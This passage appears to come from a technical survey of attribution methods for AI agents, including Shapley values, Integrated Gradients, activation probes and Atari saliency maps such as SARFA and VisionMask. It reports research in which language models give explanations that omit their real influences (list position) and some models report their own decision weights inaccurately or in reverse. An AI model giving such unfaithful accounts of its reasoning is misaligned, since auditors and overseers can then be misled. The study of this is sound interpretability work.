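With a commercial agent, nobody knows the true weights, so it is hard to tell whether an estimate is right. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues avoided this problem in *Self-Interpretability* (2025) by choosing the weights themselves. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each one five random weights between −100 and 100, for attributes such as ceiling height. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without including the weights in the training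 data.

The researchers next asked the models to make 50 new choices for each character and estimated the weights from those choices by logistic regression. The estimates correlated with the true weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. The correlations could fall short of 1 because of errors in the regression, imperfect learning by the models, or both. Running the same regression on the choices of a simple program that follows the true weights exactly would show how much of the gap comes from the regression.

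The researchers then asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute, in fresh conversations where the models could not see their earlier choices. The models could not guess the weights from common sense either, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The table shows the correlation between the weights the models stated and the weights recovered from their choices. The last column shows the results after training on examples of correct reports about other characters.

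| Weights the model had to report | Model | Before training to report | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the examples | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Learned from the examples | GPT-4o mini | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| The model's own, for new characters | GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| The model's own, for new characters | GPT-4o mini | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Versions of the models not trained on the 100 characters' choices scored only 0.10 and −0.01 on the first task, so the trained models were not just guessing what people usually want. The improvement for new characters is more useful in practice, because nobody had trained those weights into the models. But a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the variation in the weights unexplained, so an auditor could easily be misled about any single attribute.

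Accurate choices don't guarantee accurate reports. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with the open Qwen3 models. Partway through training, the choices of the largest, 32-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.82 with the true weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. After more training on choices alone, the correlation between its reports and its choices rose to 0.83. The smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well but never learned to report accurately, and two of them tended to report the opposite of the truth. Likewise, only the larger of two Gemma 4 models gave accurate reports.

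A model may also report its weights accurately without observing its own decision. Plunkett and colleagues accept that learning the weights may simply have taught the models to describe themselves correctly. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) praise the study's controls but note that the models may be drawing on stored knowledge about themselves. Stored knowledge is fine for an auditor as long as it is correct, but it could become wrong if a new prompt changes how the model chooses.

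Baig and colleagues compared choices with explanations when nobody had set the weights in advance. Each model gave a reason for its recommendation, and the researchers counted how often the reasons mentioned each attribute. In every model, attributes that mattered more tended to come up more often, with rank correlations from 0.59 to 0.85. But no model mentioned list position in more than 0.7% of its reasons, while one mentioned the chain or brand in 55%, even though position had more influence than whether the hotel belonged to a chain. A shop that relied on its refund agent's explanations could miss the kind of influence that an auditor looks for, while a randomised experiment would find it.

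Models with known weights are also useful for testing other attribution methods, since a method is clearly wrong if it gives a high score to an attribute with a weight near zero. But the characters all choose by adding up weighted attributes, so a method could pass this test and still fail on an agent that combines features differently.

### Interactions

The refund agent is one such case. Suppose the shop sends it equal numbers of the four kinds of request and fits a logit model with one weight for lateness and one for loyalty. The best fit predicts refund probabilities of 0.05 for a new customer with an on-time parcel, 0.35 when either the parcel is late or the customer is loyal, and 0.85 when both are true. All of these predictions are wrong, since the true figures are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. The model's weight for lateness is 2.34 on the log-odds scale, but the real effect is 1.35 for new customers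 and 3.04 for loyal ones.

Adding a third weight, for being both late and loyal, makes the fit exact. Baig and colleagues included a few terms like this and found that a high rating counts for more when it comes from many reviews. But ten features have 45 possible pairs, and interactions are harder to detect than the effects of single features. Their experiment could reliably detect an effect of rating alone if it was at least 2.3 points, but the combined effect of rating and number of reviews had to be at least 5.4 points. Detecting a combined effect as small as 2.3 points would take between five and six times as many choices. According to *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), estimates of interactions also depend on which levels serve as the reference.

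Converting effects into money assumes that each extra dollar has the same effect, which was not true in the hotel experiment. The first $60 of extra cost lowered the probability of a recommendation by 21.4 percentage points, and the next $60 lowered it by 8.7. Baig and colleagues divide the environmental certificate's effect by the average effect per dollar over the whole range, which makes the certificate worth $46 a night. Using only the first $60 would make it worth about $33.

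### Dominant cues

An additive model also assumes that enough of one feature can always make up for a lack of another. Cherep and colleagues suggest that many agents instead use something like a ranking, comparing ratings first and looking at price only if the ratings are equal. If so, no discount would make such an agent choose a lower-rated option, and a figure such as $16 per star would be meaningless.

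The larger effect of price among products with equal ratings fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. In a logit model with fixed weights, a discount also changes the probability most when the options are otherwise evenly matched. With the weights from the earlier example, a $20 discount raises a product's probability of being chosen by 23 percentage points when the ratings are equal, but by only 11 when the product is three stars behind. Some of the increase that Cherep and colleagues found could therefore occur without any ranking.

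A separate test by Allouah and colleagues is harder to reconcile with fixed weights. They showed the agents eight listings, identical except that one cost 1% less. According to the weights they had estimated for Claude Sonnet 4, the discount should have raised that product's share of choices from 12.5% to about 12.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 chose it 99.5% of the time, and GPT-4.1 chose it 91% of the time.

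The likely reason is that the logit model treats everything it can't explain as random noise and assumes the amount of noise is constant. On an ordinary page, where products differ in many ways, a 1% discount seldom changes the choice, so the model gives price a modest weight and treats the rest as noise. When the products are identical except for price, nothing else affects the choice, so even a tiny price difference decides it.

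Strong cues are also hard to compare by choice rate, because the agent follows all of them almost every time. Buecheler and colleagues added short sales messages to one of two matched products and recorded 113,472 choices, mostly by models from the GPT-4o period. In six of their test conditions, the agent chose the product with the message at least 95% of the time. The researchers then raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time, which took increases ranging from 1.6% to 21.4%.

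They also warn that a choice rate of 50% can be misleading. If two products are shown in random order, an agent that always takes the first option will choose each one half the time. So will an agent that considers both carefully and finds neither better. Reporting the results separately for each order distinguishes the two agents.

### Averages that fit no single decision

An accurate average effect may not match the effect for any particular kind of user. In the hotel experiment, each request came from one of three invented travellers. A top rating was worth $126 a night on average, but $98 for a family on a budget, $135 for a couple who cared about sustainability and $153 for a business traveller. Cherep and colleagues found even larger differences when they described the user's preferences to the agent. An expert's recommendation had almost no effect if the user distrusted experts, but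 determined nearly every choice if the user valued them. Averaging over both kinds of user would suggest a moderate effect, which would be wrong for both.

The average effect can have the wrong sign for most cases. If a feature lowers the probability of a refund by 0.1 for two-thirds of customers and raises it by 0.5 for the rest, its average effect is +0.1. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* makes this point about people, whose average response can have the opposite sign from the majority's preference.

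Many current agents make the same choice whenever they see the same options, so the average effect doesn't describe a change in probability in any single case. Baig and colleagues put the same 108 choices to their models five times each, at a temperature that allows some randomness. For each choice, all the Claude and Gemini models they tested this way recommended the same hotel all five times. For such a model, raising a hotel's rating either changes the recommendation or leaves it alone. An average effect of 30 percentage points means that the higher rating wins the hotel the recommendation in about 30% of cases, after subtracting any cases in which the higher rating loses it. The average doesn't show which cases those are, so a hotel that wants to know why it lost a particular booking still needs an explanation of that decision.

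## Comparison with gradient methods and with perturbation maps of images

An analyst with access to the agent's internals can explain a single decision without removing any features. A neural network computes its output through a chain of simple operations, and standard software can work backwards through them to find how fast the output changes with each input. One backward pass gives this slope for every input, whether the agent has three inputs or a quarter of a million.

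### Gradients and flat stretches

The simplest gradient-based score for feature *i* is the slope itself:

score of *i* = ∂f/∂xᵢ

Here *f* is the output to explain, such as the probability of the chosen action. In a linear model, the slope is the feature's weight. Practitioners often multiply the slope by the feature's value, as they would with a weight.

The trouble is that a slope describes only the immediate surroundings of the case. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, demonstrate this with a function of one input:

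f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

Suppose an agent decides on refunds using only *x*, a parcel's delay in days. The probability of a refund, *f*, rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. For a parcel that came two days late, the slope is 0, so a gradient method gives the delay no credit, even though it is the only thing the agent considers. The slope correctly describes the effect of another hour's delay, but it doesn't explain why this customer got a refund and a customer with a punctual parcel did not.

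Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and his co-authors propose, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a reference case *x′*, which they call the baseline, to the actual case *x*:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual case. With a baseline of no delay, the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the refund probability. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, which is equivalent to the efficiency axiom of Shapley values.

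The software replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line. Using 20 to 300 points usually brings the sum within 5% of the integral, although Sundararajan and colleagues used up to 1,000 for a translation system. They advise developers to compare the sum of the scores with the difference in output, and to add points if the two don't match.

Integrated Gradients still needs a baseline, so it has the same problem of choosing one as every other additive method. The paper suggests a black image for image models and all-zero word embeddings for text models, though the zero embeddings don't correspond to any text a person could write.

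Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can give different scores for the same baseline. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the case being explained is (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives the first input all the credit, because it is the smaller one at every point after the baseline on the straight line to the case. The Shapley value gives each input half, because neither can raise the output without the other. Sundararajan and his co-authors concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

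### Half-late parcels

Gradients require inputs that can change by small amounts, but a parcel in the refund example is either late or on time. A neural network that takes these as 1 and 0 can also take 0.5 as input, and Integrated Gradients depends on how the network behaves at such intermediate values.

Let *a* be the code for lateness and *b* the code for loyalty. Both of these formulas give exactly the refund agent's four probabilities:

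- 0.1 + 0.2a + 0.2b + 0.4ab
- 0.1 + 0.2a + 0.2b + 0.4a²b

For a loyal customer with a late parcel, compared with a baseline of a new customer with a punctual parcel, Integrated Gradients scores lateness and loyalty at 0.4 each under the formula with *ab*, but at 0.47 and 0.33 under the formula with *a²b*. The two agents treat every customer identically, and the scores differ only because the agents would treat a half-loyal customer with a half-late parcel differently. Shapley values computed from the four real cases are 0.4 and 0.4 for both agents. The marginal rule is criticised for testing agents on combinations of facts that never occur, but the gradient method here relies on facts that could not exist.

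For an agent that reads text, the gradient is taken with respect to the token embeddings, and points between two embeddings usually don't correspond to words. How well such scores work over a language-model agent's full run is a separate question, because earlier steps matter too.

### Estimating a gradient from queries

A gradient is a property of the function from inputs to outputs, though people often treat it as information about a network's internals. If two networks give the same output for every possible input, including fractional ones, they have the same gradients, even if they are built differently. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance and argue that every attribution method should have it.

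Some methods that need access to a network's internals can score the same inputs differently for two networks that compute the same function. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), for example, pass the output score back through the network's layers by special rules. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two such networks and found that each method's scores differed between them. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), SHAP and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, give the same scores for any two networks that compute the same function.

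It follows that an outsider can estimate a gradient when the inputs are continuous and the agent reports its probabilities. The simplest way is finite differences. The analyst raises one input by a small step δ, leaves the others alone, and divides the change in output by the step:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x with xᵢ + δ) − f(x)] / δ

Changing one feature at a time takes one query for the unchanged case and one for each feature. An agent with ten sensor readings needs only eleven queries, but *Prior Convictions* (2018) puts the number at 268,204 for a single image with Inception v3, an image classifier.

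The analyst can reduce the number of queries by changing all the inputs at once in random directions. *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data* (2019) uses an estimator of this kind:

gradient ≈ (d/q) · Σ [f(x + μu) − f(x)]/μ · u

The sum runs over *q* random directions *u* of length 1, *d* is the number of inputs, and μ is the step size. On average, this gives the gradient of a slightly blurred version of *f*, in which each output is an average of *f*'s outputs over nearby inputs.

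*On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (Cai and Wunder, 2023) extended the idea to Integrated Gradients. Its method, GEEX, picks random points on the line from the baseline to the image, adds random noise to each, and queries the model. It then finds which pixels' noise correlated with higher outputs. Cai and Wunder used 5,000 queries per explanation.

Cai and Wunder compared methods by deleting pixels in order of score and averaging the proportional loss of confidence, so a higher figure is better. On small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, GEEX scored 0.947 and Integrated Gradients, which had full access to the model, scored 0.943. On colour photographs from ImageNet, where each deleted pixel was replaced by its value in a blurred copy, GEEX scored 0.795 and Integrated Gradients 0.881. GEEX moved closer to Integrated Gradients as they allowed more queries.

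Plain gradients did much worse in the same photograph test. SmoothGrad, with full access, scored 0.378, and gradients estimated from queries scored 0.381, while deleting pixels at random scored 0.400. Full access didn't help because the limitation lay in the gradient itself. The result also depends partly on how pixels are removed. With random noise in place of the deleted pixels, SmoothGrad scored 0.856 and beat random deletion, which scored 0.743.

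Small changes to a feature are almost useless for measuring its effect when an agent samples its actions. Suppose a feature runs from 0 to 1 and the probability of the action is close to 0.5. Measuring the effect of a switch from 0 to 1 with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 50 runs at each end. Measuring a slope with the same standard error and a step of 0.01 takes about 500,000 runs at each end, because dividing by the step multiplies the error by 100. Small changes work no better if the agent always takes its most likely action, since the action will nearly always stay the same. Black-box methods therefore have a practical reason to make large changes to features.

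### What only activations contain

No set of queries can determine an agent's activations, the numbers that its network computes on the way to its output. Two agents can produce the same output for every input and still have completely different activations.

The probes in *Beyond the Black Box* illustrate what activations can add. They predict from a model's activations whether its next step requires a tool, and they were right 75.3% of the time for GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% for Gemma 3 27B. Both models have public weights, and about half the steps in the test sets required a tool.

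When the researchers replayed 760 tasks, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool on 34.2% of the steps that needed one. The most useful result is that the probe had flagged about three-quarters of those failures, roughly 258 of 343. In a log of actions, wrongly skipping a tool looks the same as rightly answering directly, but the activations often differed between the two cases. However, on the test set, the probe also raised false alarms on 23% of the steps that needed no tool.

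A probe shows that information is present in the activations, not that the agent uses it, so it doesn't explain the decision in the way an attribution score does. Because a language model represents tone while processing the email, a probe on the refund agent might detect the customer's tone perfectly even though tone has no effect on the refund. The need for a tool may also be obvious from the request, so comparing the probe with a classifier given only the text would show how much the activations contribute.

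*Beyond the Black Box* makes a similarly limited claim. Its main probes read activations that have been translated into features people can label, such as "numerical data". Setting ten of these features to zero changed the GPT-OSS probe's answer on four of ten test steps. That shows what the probe relies on, but the researchers did not intervene on the agent, so they don't claim that the features cause it to call a tool. Probes on the raw activations were more accurate on the main test set, but the researchers accept the lower accuracy because an auditor can inspect the labelled features.

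### Hiding parts of an image

Many agents trained by reinforcement learning receive only screen images as input. These images have no named features, so researchers usually score pixels or patches of pixels and display the scores as a saliency map, a coloured overlay on the image. Some maps are computed from gradients, and others by perturbing the image. The perturbation methods are black-box methods like those for named features, except that the features are regions of an image.

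Occlusion is leave-one-out for pictures. The analyst slides a square across the frame, covers what is under it with a plain colour, and records how far the score of the chosen action falls:

score of a region = q(I) − q(I′)

Here *I* is the original frame, *I′* is the frame with the region covered, and *q* is the agent's score for the action. Like leave-one-out, occlusion can miss information that appears in two places.

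The square is also a new object in the picture. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, point out that a grey square might make a classifier more confident that it is looking at an elephant. They therefore blur a small area instead:

I′ = I · (1 − M) + A · M

Here *A* is a blurred copy of the whole frame, and *M* is a mask that is close to 1 at the chosen point and fades to 0 around it. Blurring the ball in Pong spreads out its pixels, which makes its position less certain without adding a hard edge. The score of a point is half the squared change in the agent's outputs:

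S = ½ · ‖π_u(I) − π_u(I′)‖²

The symbol π_u stands for the logits, the raw scores for all the actions before the network turns them into probabilities. Logits gave sharper maps than probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues made another map the same way for the agent's estimate of its future reward. Their frames were 80 by 80 pixels, and they scored every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 perturbed frames instead of 6,400.

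"Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents" describes its blur-based score as a rough gradient in one chosen direction. An ordinary gradient covers every possible change to the pixels, including specks of colour that no game would display, while blurring tests only one, visually meaningful change. The paper predicts that this will produce clearer maps, and in its examples it does.

The maps suggested some surprising strategies. One agent beat the built-in Pong opponent over 95% of the time with a shot the opponent could not return. After watching it play, the researchers thought it lured the opponent down the screen and then aimed high. But as the ball approached, the map highlighted little besides the agent's paddle, and not the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a fixed sequence of moves that worked against this opponent.

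The agent may also have worked out the ball's path from earlier frames, since it had a memory and the method blurred only the current frame. The ball would then score near zero too. The map shows only that the agent didn't need to see the ball clearly at that moment, not that it ignored the ball. Researchers later tested claims of this kind in Breakout by altering the game, and found that the claims often failed.

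These maps require more than the agent's actions. The policy map needs logits, and the reward map needs an estimate that the agent computes during training but need not output in use. An outsider who saw only actions would have to repeat each perturbed frame many times or record only whether the action changed.

### SARFA

The blur score combines changes to every action. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, use a chess position to show why this can mislead. In that position, the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing that queen makes every white move worse, so a method that looks for any large change will highlight it.

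Their method, SARFA, needs the agent's value Q(s, a) for every action *a* in state *s*, meaning the total reward it expects after taking that action. It first turns the values into shares that add up to 1:

P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b)

The sum runs over all actions *b* that are legal both before and after the change. Specificity is the fall in the chosen action's share when the analyst perturbs a feature, which turns the state *s* into *s′*:

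Δp = P(s, chosen) − P(s′, chosen)

If removing the queen lowers the value of every move by the same amount, the shares stay the same and Δp is 0.

Relevance concerns the other actions. SARFA leaves out the chosen action, recalculates the shares of the rest, and measures how much they shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. It converts D into a similarity, K = 1/(1 + D), which is 1 if the other actions keep their relative standing and falls towards 0 as they change. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two quantities:

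S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Suppose an agent can grant a refund, refuse it or ask for a photograph, with shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Hiding one fact changes them to 0.3, 0.35 and 0.35, so Δp is 0.3, K is 1 and the score is 0.46. Hiding another fact changes them to 0.3, 0.63 and 0.07. Δp is still 0.3, but K drops to 0.73 because refusing gains share while asking for a photograph loses it. The score drops only to 0.43, and even the most extreme shift between those two actions would lower it only to about 0.40. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two parts, so the relevance term K makes little difference when Δp is modest.

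SARFA scores also depend on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten would leave the agent's best action the same in every state, but it would make the shares much more extreme and change the scores.

Puri and colleagues showed fifteen chess puzzles to forty club-level players. The players solved 57% without a map, 72% with SARFA maps and 41% with maps based on the method of Greydanus and colleagues. The paper's table lists 25% for maps based only on the change in the chosen move's value, but its text describes these maps as slightly better than no map, so that comparison is unreliable.

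The study measures how well a map works as a hint. The maps explained Stockfish's move, which was the move the players were trying to find, so highlighting the right pieces would have helped them however Stockfish had reached its choice. Puri and colleagues also compared the maps with pieces that three experts had marked as important in 100 puzzles. SARFA matched the experts best, but this comparison also tests agreement with people rather than fidelity to the program.

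### Tests on four Atari games

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, made what they believed was the first computational comparison of how faithful such maps are to reinforcement-learning agents. They trained agents with DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, on Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders. They then compared occlusion, the blur method, SARFA, LIME and RISE on 1,000 states from each game. RISE hides random parts of the image thousands of times and scores each pixel by the agent's average output on the frames where that pixel was visible.

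In one test, researchers replaced the agent's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. A map that stays the same after this can't depend on what the agent learned. Most of the methods passed. The blur maps changed little when they randomised the output layer, which has the most direct effect on the choice of action. Covering regions in black instead of blurring them didn't fix this, but scoring only the chosen action did. LIME's maps kept many of the same edges, probably because LIME divided the image into the same patches each time.

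The other test, insertion, starts with a completely hidden frame and reveals 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the image, beginning with those the map ranks highest. If the map is right, the agent's output should rise quickly, so the area under the curve should be large.

For these agents the researchers had to decide which output to measure. A DQN agent gives each action a Q-value, which mixes two things. One is how good the situation is, whatever the agent does next. The other is the advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the alternatives:

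Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a)

If Pac-Man has just cleared most of a maze, every move may have a high Q-value, while the advantage of turning left depends on where the ghosts are. Huber and colleagues measured the Q-value as a guide to how good the situation is and the advantage as a guide to the choice of action. The table gives the average area under each curve, Q-value first and advantage second, when black pixels hid the rest of the frame. Higher is better, but figures are comparable only for the same measure and game.

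| Method | Ms. Pac-Man | Breakout | Frostbite | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 3.08 / 1.23 | 3.16 / 0.02 | 5.65 / 0.59 | 1.01 / 0.28 |
| Blur | 0.66 / 0.15 | 3.04 / 0.19 | 0.58 / 0.20 | 0.73 / 0.26 |
| SARFA | 0.83 / 1.70 | 1.97 / 0.53 | 1.53 / 1.22 | 0.74 / 0.59 |
| RISE | 1.01 / 0.21 | 3.39 / 0.29 | 2.40 / 0.25 | 0.89 / 0.21 |
| LIME (SLIC patches) | 2.47 / 0.67 | 6.12 / 0.71 | 3.25 / 0.26 | 1.11 / 0.29 |
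| Random map | 0.53 / 0.06 | 2.13 / 0.07 | 0.51 / 0.16 | 0.56 / 0.13 |

SARFA was best at finding what drove the choice of action in three of the four games, and occlusion or LIME was best at finding what drove the value. None of the SARFA maps the researchers examined highlighted the score display, while all the other methods regularly did. The display is a good indicator of how well the game is going but has little bearing on whether to turn left. Both kinds of map can therefore be right, but someone asking why the agent turned left needs the SARFA map.

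The results changed when the test hid parts of the frame with random noise instead of black. For the advantage, a random map beat every method in Frostbite and Space Invaders. Occlusion's Q-value result in Ms. Pac-Man fell to 0.54. Using grey patches instead of black ones raised it to 2.98, but lowered its result on the black test to about the level of a random map. Huber and colleagues had tried 4,918 combinations of settings to find ones that worked on both tests. The test therefore largely measures whether the method that produced the map hides pixels in the same way as the test does.

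### Gradient methods on the same agents

In *XRL-Bench*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared gradient and perturbation methods on the same agents, in four games with named features and two with images. In some tests, they set the highest- or lowest-ranked features to zero and recorded how often the agent kept its action. In others, they added a little random noise to those features and measured how much the output changed.

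Xiong and colleagues conclude that gradient methods are clearly more faithful for images, and these methods did win most of their image comparisons, with exceptions in Breakout and Pong. When they set the important pixels to zero in Breakout, the agent kept its action 25% of the time with SARFA's ranking, 26% with the blur ranking and 29% with that of Integrated Gradients (lower is better). In Pong, adding noise to the pixels ranked highest by SARFA and the blur method changed the output more than adding it to those ranked highest by Integrated Gradients. The noise tests favour gradient methods, since a gradient by definition predicts the effect of small changes. Xiong and colleagues also ranked features both with and without regard to sign and kept the better result, which can't help SARFA or the blur method because their scores are never negative.

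For games with named features, Xiong and colleagues trained a surrogate, an ensemble of decision trees, on records of the agent's states and actions, then computed the trees' Shapley values. This method, TabularSHAP, came first in seven of eight tests that set features to zero, ahead of gradient methods with full access to the network, but it was only average in the noise tests. In a basketball game with 520 features, it took 0.003 seconds per decision, while some other methods took around ten seconds.

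NetEase, the games company where the researchers work, used TabularSHAP to investigate a computer-controlled fighter that attacked twice before using a special move, when an expert would attack once. In the explanation of the second attack, the feature that counted most against the special move was the one recording whether that move was available. It was set to "unavailable" because a programming error stopped the game from registering, after the first attack, that the fighter was still on the ground. After the developers corrected the error, the fighter learned the expert sequence. The explanation helped them find the fault because it identified a feature named "special move available". A map of bright pixels might not have led them to it.

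### VisionMask

Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, trained a separate network, VisionMask, to produce the maps. It looks at a frame and outputs one mask for each available action, with a number from 0 to 1 for every pixel. During training, the researchers put each mask over the frame, replace the hidden pixels with the game's background, and give the result to the agent. The training rewards masks that meet four conditions:

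- With the mask for the chosen action, the agent still chooses that action.
- With the mask for any other action, the agent moves away from the chosen one.
- With only the pixels that a mask hides, the agent has no preference among its actions.
- The mask shows only a small part of the frame.

Zuo and colleagues call VisionMask model-agnostic because the trained network needs only a frame and an action. But training it requires passing gradients back through the agent, whose parameters stay fixed, and each new agent needs a new VisionMask. An outsider can therefore use VisionMask only if someone with access to the agent's network, such as its developer, has already trained one for that agent.

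In tests across six environments, including Super Mario Bros and a driving simulator, agents shown only the pixels that VisionMask selected chose their original action between 88% and 99.6% of the time. In Super Mario Bros the figure was 96%, compared with 92% for Explainer (an earlier trained method), 81% for RISE, and 17% for both SARFA and the blur method.

That last gap makes the older methods look worse than they are, because VisionMask is trained on almost exactly this task, while SARFA and the blur method score regions one at a time and were not designed to produce a picture an agent could play from. On the insertion test, where only the order of the pixels matters, VisionMask still led in Super Mario Bros with 67.6, against 49.0 for Explainer and 21.4 for SARFA. In the driving simulator, it led SARFA by only 25.8 to 25.6.

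Replacing hidden pixels with black instead of the background cut VisionMask's insertion score in Super Mario Bros from 67.5 to 51.7, but improved its result on the opposite test, which deletes the highest-ranked pixels first. Training through the agent also risks teaching the mask network to find a few pixels that trigger the right action when everything else is hidden, even if the agent relies on other pixels when it sees the full frame.

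Zuo and colleagues also showed VisionMask's maps to 63 people, and over 89% found them helpful for understanding the agent's decisions. This is weak evidence that the maps are accurate, since Zhang and colleagues found that people may like explanations that don't fit the agent.

### The missing answer key

All of these comparisons judge a map by hiding pixels and watching how the agent responds. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could find no such test that separated a bad explanation from a bad model or from the side effects of hiding pixels. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, warns that results still depend on the size of the hidden regions, what replaces them, and whether the test tracks the predicted answer or the correct one.

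Some researchers use maps to track an agent's development rather than to explain a single decision. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how LRP maps change during training, and reports earlier work in which agents' maps became more like human players' gaze as the agents improved. Such a trend can be informative even if individual maps are noisy, but a resemblance to human gaze doesn't show that a map is correct.

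Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, aim to let researchers test explanations against a known mechanism. They built a software version of the Atari 2600 that reproduces the console's memory and screen exactly in all 64 supported games and provides gradients from the screen back to individual bytes of a game's program. Because engineers know how every part of the console works, they can check an explanation of what put a pixel on the screen. Maier and colleagues have so far demonstrated this only in a small study of how the joystick affects the picture, and have not ranked any methods. Such tests also cover only the console, not an agent playing on it, so a method could pass them all and still fail on a trained network.

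Until someone builds such a test for agents, the choice between methods depends mainly on what access the analyst has and what they want to know. For a shop with a commercial refund agent and a short list of features, the methods in the last three rows of the table are usually the only realistic options.

| Family | Access | Cost | Suitable inputs | Sensitive to | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
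| Plain gradients | Gradients, or probabilities and many queries | One backward pass, or one query per feature plus one | Continuous | Flat stretches of the function | What would a tiny change do? |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients, or probabilities and many queries | Usually 20–300 backward passes, or thousands of queries | Continuous, including pixels and embeddings | Baseline; behaviour between real inputs | How does the gap from the baseline divide among the inputs? |
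| Activation probes | Internal activations and labelled examples | Training once, then one reading per step | Anything the network processes | Labels; choice of layers | What information is present before the agent acts? |
| Occlusion and blur maps | Scores for one or all actions | One query per region | Images | Size of region; colour or blur | Where does hiding something change the output? |
| SARFA | Values of all actions | One query per region | Images and game boards | How regions are hidden; scale of rewards | What favours this action over the others? |
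| VisionMask | Gradients in training, then frames and actions | Training for each agent, then one pass per frame | Images | Replacement for hidden pixels; permitted mask size | Which pixels are enough to reproduce the action? |
| Shapley values of named features | Probabilities or repeated actions | Up to 2ᵈ subsets, or a sample of orders | Any listed features | Removal rule; reference case | How does the gap from the reference divide among the features? |
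| Surrogate models | Logged decisions, sometimes queries | Training once, then very little | Any listed features | Quality of the imitation; correlated features | Which features predict the agent's choice? |
| Randomised choice experiments | Single actions | Often thousands of choices | Features the analyst can vary | Range of values; form of the model | What does the agent favour on average? |

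## Features at different levels of abstraction

Before computing any scores, an analyst has to decide how fine the features should be. The table describes two decisions at three levels.

| Level | An agent moves its paddle up in Pong | The refund agent grants a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | The brightness of each of 6,400 pixels | Each word of the customer's email |
| Middle | The positions of the ball and both paddles | Each sentence of the email, or each field of the order record |
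| Coarse | Whether the ball is above the agent's paddle | Each document: the email, the order record, the returns policy |

A black-box method works at any of these levels, as long as the analyst can set the features and see what the agent does. More abstract features are harder to set. Anyone with a frame of Pong can blur part of it, but moving the ball properly requires control of the game. More abstract features therefore require more control over the agent's environment, but no more access to the agent itself.

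The level of abstraction can change the attribution scores. Suppose the refund agent assumes that a parcel was on time unless the customer's email says it was late. A loyal customer's email includes the sentence "The parcel was not late", and the agent grants the refund with probability 0.3. Deleting "not" raises the probability to 0.9, so leave-one-out gives that word a score of −0.6. Deleting the whole sentence leaves the probability at 0.3, so the sentence scores 0. Both scores are correct, because deleting "not" makes the email report a delay, while without the sentence the agent still assumes that the parcel was on time.

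### One fact in two fields

Splitting a fact into parts can change the scores of other features too. Suppose the shop records lateness in two fields, one from the courier and one from the warehouse, and the agent treats a parcel as late if either field records a delay. Both fields record a delay for a loyal customer's parcel. The probability of a refund is still 0.9, compared with 0.1 for a new customer whose parcel came on time.

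The two fields and loyalty, treated as separate features, can be added in six orders. A field adds 0.2 in the two orders where it comes first, 0.6 in the one order where it follows loyalty but precedes the other field, and nothing in the remaining three. Its Shapley value is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.6)/6, or 0.17. Loyalty adds 0.2 in the two orders where it comes first and 0.6 in the other four, so it gets 0.47. When lateness was a single feature, it and loyalty got 0.4 each.

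The agent treats every customer as before, but lateness gets less credit because it now takes up two places in the order. Loyalty is less likely to come first, so it more often gets the larger increase of 0.6. With *k* lateness fields, their total credit is 0.2 + 0.4/(k + 1). For nine fields, the total is 0.24, or less than 0.03 per field.

The Owen value prevents this. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) defines it as a Shapley value that counts only the orders in which the members of each group are next to each other. If the two fields form a group, four orders remain, with loyalty before or after both fields. Each field then gets 0.2 and loyalty gets 0.4.

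Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, give the general formula:

ωᵢ = Σ Σ [ |T|! (m − |T| − 1)! / m! ] · [ |K|! (s − |K| − 1)! / s! ] · [ v(Q and K and i) − v(Q and K) ]

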